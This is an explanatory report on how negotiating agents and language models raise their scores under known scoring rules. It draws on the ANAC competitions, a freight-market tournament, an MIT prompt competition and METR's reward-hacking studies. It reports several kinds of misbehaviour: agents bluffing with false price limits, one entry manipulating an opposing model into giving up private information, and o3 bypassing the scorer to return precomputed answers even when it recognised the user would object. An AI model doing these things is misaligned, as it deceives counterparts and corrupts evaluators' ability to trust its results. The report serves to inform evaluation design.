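Harder bargaining can also involve false statements, and none of these rewards penalizes them. The trained seller of the stroller caddy, whose cost was $18.75, told a buyer, "I cannot go below $34.99", and later sold it for $32.50. In the earlier study, the trained buyer offered $30 for a beauty product and said it could go no higher, although its budget was $56.

These examples don't show that training made the models less honest, because even the untrained seller told a buyer that its minimum was $20 and then accepted $19. Counting false statements before and after training, as Zhu and colleagues did for PieArena's negotiators, would show whether the reward had encouraged them. Higher profits alone wouldn't show this, because a bluff and a fair argument can lead to the same price.

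## When competitors and agents exploit a known score

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how much to tell the agent about how it would be scored. But in a competition, the people who build the agents read the scoring rules in advance and try to win under them, so the evaluation is optimization-aware even if the agent never sees a formula.

### Programs built to win

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. Entrants submit programs that bargain with one another in a round-robin tournament. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), each program's utility function stays private and fixed during the talks, and the organizers used to grade programs by their average individual utility. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a 2022 entry, lists a second measure for that year, the sum of both sides' utilities.

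Entrants get plenty of help fitting their programs to the score. Practice tournaments run throughout the season, and ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* encourages teams to watch the standings and keep uploading new versions until the deadline. The code of past entries is also public, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

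Knowing the scoring rule can change how a negotiator should act. In one scenario from 2025, a job hunter negotiates with several employers in turn and is scored on the utility of its best deal. If it already has an offer worth 0.7, it loses nothing if the next talks fail, so it should ask the next employer for more than 0.7. A program that treated each negotiation separately might accept 0.6, which would add nothing to its score.

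Years of tuning to one game can also produce programs that are good mainly at that game. In ANAC's supply-chain league, where programs buy materials and sell products for simulated factories, every finalist from 2020 until 2025 could beat the previous year's winner. In 2025, the 2024 winner of one track stayed at the top. Aydoğan and colleagues report that the winners of both tracks relied more on rules of thumb specific to the game than on complex models of their opponents.

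The test scenarios may be too regular. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent. MiCRO beat the strongest entries from four ANAC editions by exploiting regularities in how the competition's scenarios assign utilities. It broke no rules and its deals were real, but if such a simple strategy can win, a high rank in those editions is weak evidence of skill at modeling an opponent.

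Under the 2026 rules of the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), ANAC's main league, an agent earns its individual advantage from the deal, and the two agents split an extra point according to how well each misled the other's model of its preferences. If these parts are added together, an agent that gains 0.5 from its deal and 0.8 of the extra point scores 1.3, while one that gains 0.7 from its deal and 0.2 of the extra point scores 0.9. A user who cared only about the deal would choose the second agent, despite its lower score.

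In its 2026 league for agents that negotiate with people, ANAC named separate winners for individual advantage and for how people rated the agents, rather than combining the two measures.

### Language models against optimizing programs

An ANAC entrant can spend months on a strategy, while a language model with an ordinary prompt has to work one out as it negotiates. In November 2026, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers haggle over the price of a job, with six moves per side. A matching procedure then pairs them up, as far as possible giving shippers their cheapest deal and carriers their best-paid one. Anyone without a match scores zero for that day.

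The strongest hand-designed program, OPT2, looks for the offer *x* with the highest expected value:

expected value = P(x) × v(x) + (1 − P(x)) × c(x)

P(x) is the estimated chance that the counterpart accepts. OPT2 estimates this by fitting a line to the counterpart's past offers and extending it one step. The value v(x) runs from 0 at the worst price the program may accept to 1 at its target. The term c(x) is the estimated value of continuing to bargain. A second program, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers and separately learned when to accept.

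Nine open-weight language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters received their exact limits and the full history of offers. Each played 40 simulated days in each role alongside OPT2, ML2 and R, a simple rule-based program. The table counts the comparisons between a language model and a program on the same side of the market.

| Rival program | Language model clearly worse | No clear difference | Language model clearly better |
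|---|---|---|---|
| OPT2 or ML2 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| R | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the four wins against R came from models that rarely made a match. As carriers, Llama 3.2 1B made one on 38% of days and DeepSeek-R1 70B on only 3%. DeepSeek's rate was low mostly because it exceeded the 90-second time limit on the researchers' workstation. R lost an average of $61 per day as a carrier, so a rival could beat it by failing to answer and scoring zero.

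Carriers in this market can also lose money on a deal within their limits. They may accept a price up to 7.5% below the route's reference price, but the evaluator measures profit from the reference price. Reference prices average about $1,900, so a carrier that concedes to its limit loses around $140. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B found a match every day and lost an average of $113 and $136, respectively. If their prompts gave only the limits, these losses could have looked like small gains.

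This can't be the whole explanation, because OPT2 and ML2 also treat the limit as zero and both made money. When the language models acted as shippers, their limits were true break-even points, and most of the models still overpaid. Llama 3.1 8B found a match every day and earned $549 on average, less than half of OPT2's $1,149. An agent that knows its exact limit can tell which deals to refuse, but it still has to work out how much better than the limit it can do.

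Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, earning $1,264 as a shipper, more than any of the three programs, although the differences were not statistically significant. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models now available. On TERMS-Bench, twelve of thirteen language models beat the fixed-concession programs.

The tournament also included programs trained with reinforcement learning. One was trained for the wrong score, because its reward depended on the price it got in isolated talks with no competitors. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, the share of days on which it found a match as a carrier fell from 62% to 16%. A second version earned its full reward only if it won the match against rivals. Its match rate stayed above 91% in every condition, but its average profit as a carrier in the balanced market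 was $29, compared with $90 for the first version. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace the low profit to an input that never varied in training, so the reward may not be the cause.

### What the MIT entrants knew

In early 2025, researchers at MIT ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 180,000 negotiations, about 116,000 of them in the final round. Each of the 197 finalists' agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles, in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the prompts.

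The instructions named four criteria: claiming value, creating value, making a positive impression on the counterpart, and efficiency. They gave no formulas or weights. Entrants could practice on the sale of a lamp. The researchers then tested the entrants' prompts on the sale of a table and told them how they compared with others. Entrants had five more days to revise their prompts before the final. The researchers warned them not to fit their prompts to the practice scenarios, although one of these was a rental negotiation, like one of the three scenarios in the final.

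| Measure | How the researchers calculated it | What did well |
|---|---|---|
| Value claimed | Improvement over the best alternative, or the agent's own points | Careful planning; manipulating the opposing model |
| Value created | Both sides' points added together | Careful planning; warmth |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | A questionnaire that the opposing model answered | Warmth; careful planning |
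| Efficiency | Number of messages needed to agree | Less dominant agents |

NegoMate was the overall winner, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Its creator had it analyze its role, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before bargaining. Vaccaro and colleagues describe what appears to be the same entry, which earned the most points in the scenarios with several issues, had the second-highest satisfaction rating and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created. These results fit the evidence from PieArena's scaffold, where planning helped some models without any information about the score.

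Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness). In the rental scenario, agents whose prompts were rated 10 points warmer earned about 46 more points per negotiation on average, because they reached more deals. When a negotiation did end in a deal, they earned about 18 fewer points.

In the rental talks, each side got 500 points if the talks failed and an average of about 2,700 if they reached a deal. An agent that won 200 extra points per deal by pushing harder would therefore score lower overall if pushing harder made it lose more than one deal in twelve. The agent in one entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" combined warmth with firm demands and did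 well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving its counterparts satisfied.

Two other measures, value creation and satisfaction, also depended mostly on whether there was a deal. Job contracts were worth a combined 4,300 points or so, with little variation, and failed talks were worth 1,000. At the reported deal rate of 69%, this gives an average of about 3,280 points, almost exactly the published 3,267. An agent's "value creation" in this scenario was therefore nearly determined by its deal rate. Satisfaction ratings in the rental scenario typically varied by about 0.2 points among negotiations that ended in a deal, compared with 1.6 across all negotiations. So an agent that scored well on several measures may only have been better at reaching deals.

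Entrants seem to have drawn a different lesson from their feedback, since the 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused this. The feedback also came from negotiating a single price, whereas two of the three final scenarios had several issues. Nobody tested whether these entrants would have done better with their original prompts.

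Warmth might matter less in other markets. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when its counterpart is cold or disrespectful.

One entry, among the best at claiming value, manipulated the opposing model into giving up private information instead of bargaining for it. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall result. If the competition had scored only value claimed, the entry would have looked like an outstanding negotiator.

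The satisfaction measure helped here, but it doesn't reliably detect manipulation. A different entry might manipulate its counterpart and still leave it satisfied, while an honest agent that bargained hard might get a poor rating. An evaluator has to read the transcript to find out what an agent did.

### When an agent can reach its scorer

The strongest evidence of agents attacking the scoring process comes from programming. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring code or task setup rather than doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several attempts by OpenAI's o3. When o3 was asked to write a fast program for a calculation, its code found the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and prevented the system from measuring the program's real running time.

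METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which METR suggests made the function easier to bypass and made o3 more likely to consider doing so.

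METR also gives two other possible explanations, which are that the RE-Bench tasks are harder and that the scaffolding around the model was different. The searches for cheating also differed. On RE-Bench, METR's staff read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had already found cheating among the high scores, while on HCAST they read only the runs that another model had flagged. They may therefore have missed more cases on HCAST, which would exaggerate the ratio. A controlled test would use the same tasks with the scoring function visible in half the runs.

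Rewording the goal made little difference to o3's cheating on one RE-Bench task, where METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, the increase could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

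Confusion about the goal doesn't explain all of this. After o3 made one of its plans to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. People who attempted METR's tasks had money at stake and could also have gained by cheating, but METR knows of only one who used a comparable trick.

Other models besides o3 have this problem. *EvilGenie* (November 2025), a benchmark, found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a related case in which Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks reduced the models' performance by about 15%.

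These rates don't transfer to negotiation. A coding agent's programs often run on the same system as the scorer. The informed buyer in AgoraBench sees the scoring formula in its prompt, but it can only write messages and make offers. The evaluator calculates the score elsewhere, so the buyer can't alter the calculation. METR's RE-Bench agents could both read their scorer and interfere with it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading alone.

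A negotiation agent that can run code or edit files is in a position more like o3's. An agent that only writes messages may still be able to influence its score if another model judges the transcript. In the MIT competition, the opposing model filled out the satisfaction questionnaire, so an agent that manipulated that model could in principle have affected the rating too.

In Andon Labs' simulations of a vending business, an agent runs the business, negotiates with suppliers and is told that its final balance is the score, which gives it a reason to bargain for low prices. If the balance ignored bills due after the last day, the agent could also raise its score by ordering stock on credit and delaying payment. If it could edit the accounts, it could raise the balance without selling anything. The instruction to maximize the balance would be the same in each case, so an evaluator would have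 to check how the agent raised it.

METR's work is still a reason for caution, because a capable model may exploit its scorer even when it can recognize that the user wouldn't want this, and forbidding it in the prompt may not help. Evaluators of negotiating agents should keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach and examine unusually high scores by hand.

Evaluators should not rely on a held-out metric alone. In *EvilGenie*, a language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. A held-out metric in negotiation could similarly miss manipulation, since an agent that manipulated its counterpart might still get good prices, a high deal rate and a large profit.

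### Three ways to raise a known score

An agent optimizes legitimately when it uses what it knows about the score to get outcomes that the evaluator or user wants. The job-hunting agent that already has a good offer does this when it asks the next employer for more. The strategy may not work under another scoring rule, but the agent hasn't made the score misleading.

An agent exploits a badly weighted formula when it pursues what the formula overvalues. A buyer that pays its full limit gains nothing, but it still gets almost half the maximum score under MERIT. The agent may be following its instructions exactly, and the evaluator can fix the problem only by changing the formula or adding another measure.

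An agent can exploit a score this way without intending to cheat. MIRI retells a case that OpenAI described in April 2026, in which a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs during training) gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI then used some of their outputs to train further models, which made the habit worse. A negotiating agent trained with a flawed reward could similarly pick up a bad habit without ever seeing the scoring formula.

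Interference is different because the agent changes the process meant to test it. It may tamper with the scoring program, or manipulate the opposing model into no longer bargaining for its own side. The resulting score is a poor measure of how well the agent negotiates, even if the scoring formula is perfect.

Bluffing is harder to classify. A buyer that falsely claims to have a cheaper quote is trying to change the seller's beliefs, but the seller can still doubt the claim and keep bargaining. In ANL 2026, misleading an opponent about one's preferences was part of the task, so doing it well was legitimate optimization, but a company might forbid its purchasing agent to do the same. A bluff becomes interference when the counterpart can no longer weigh what it hears and act in its own interest. With a language model, that may be difficult to judge from the transcript.

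Negotiation may be hard to game because a live opponent, such as a seller, can refuse a bad offer. In a programming test, there is no opponent to object when an agent finds a shortcut.

| How the score rises | Example | Does a live counterpart prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate optimization | A job hunter with one good offer asks the next employer for more | It resists, which is part of the test |
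| Exploiting the formula | A buyer pays its full limit to collect the bonus for closing | No, because the seller gains |
| Interfering with the counterpart | An entry manipulates the opposing model | Only if the counterpart withstands it |
| Interfering with the scorer | An agent edits the record of its final balance | No, because the counterpart has no control over the score |

The reply is good when the two sides' interests conflict and the score follows the user's interest. If a buyer's score is the dollars it saves, each extra dollar must come from a seller that would rather keep it. A higher score is then decent evidence of better bargaining against that seller, provided the buyer hasn't manipulated it.

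Two kinds of score-raising mislead an evaluator, interference and exploitation of the formula, but the reply addresses only interference aimed at the counterpart. It doesn't address exploitation, because a seller has no reason to stop a buyer from overpaying, and two agents that both get a bonus for closing can raise each other's scores by agreeing quickly.

Even against interference with the counterpart, a live opponent protects the score only to the extent that it can resist. The manipulative entry in the MIT competition faced 196 other agents, but they all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so nearly all of them shared that model's weaknesses. Their creators' prompts may have made some more resistant, but evidently not enough of them. Testing against several different models would make a weakness in any one of them less useful to exploit.

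Testing agents against people would help too, because people would probably recognize a request for their private limits as inappropriate. Vaccaro and colleagues had begun testing the entries this way, and 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations by the time of their report. They estimated that ranking the agents reliably would take at least 100 such negotiations per agent, or almost 20,000 for all 197 finalists.
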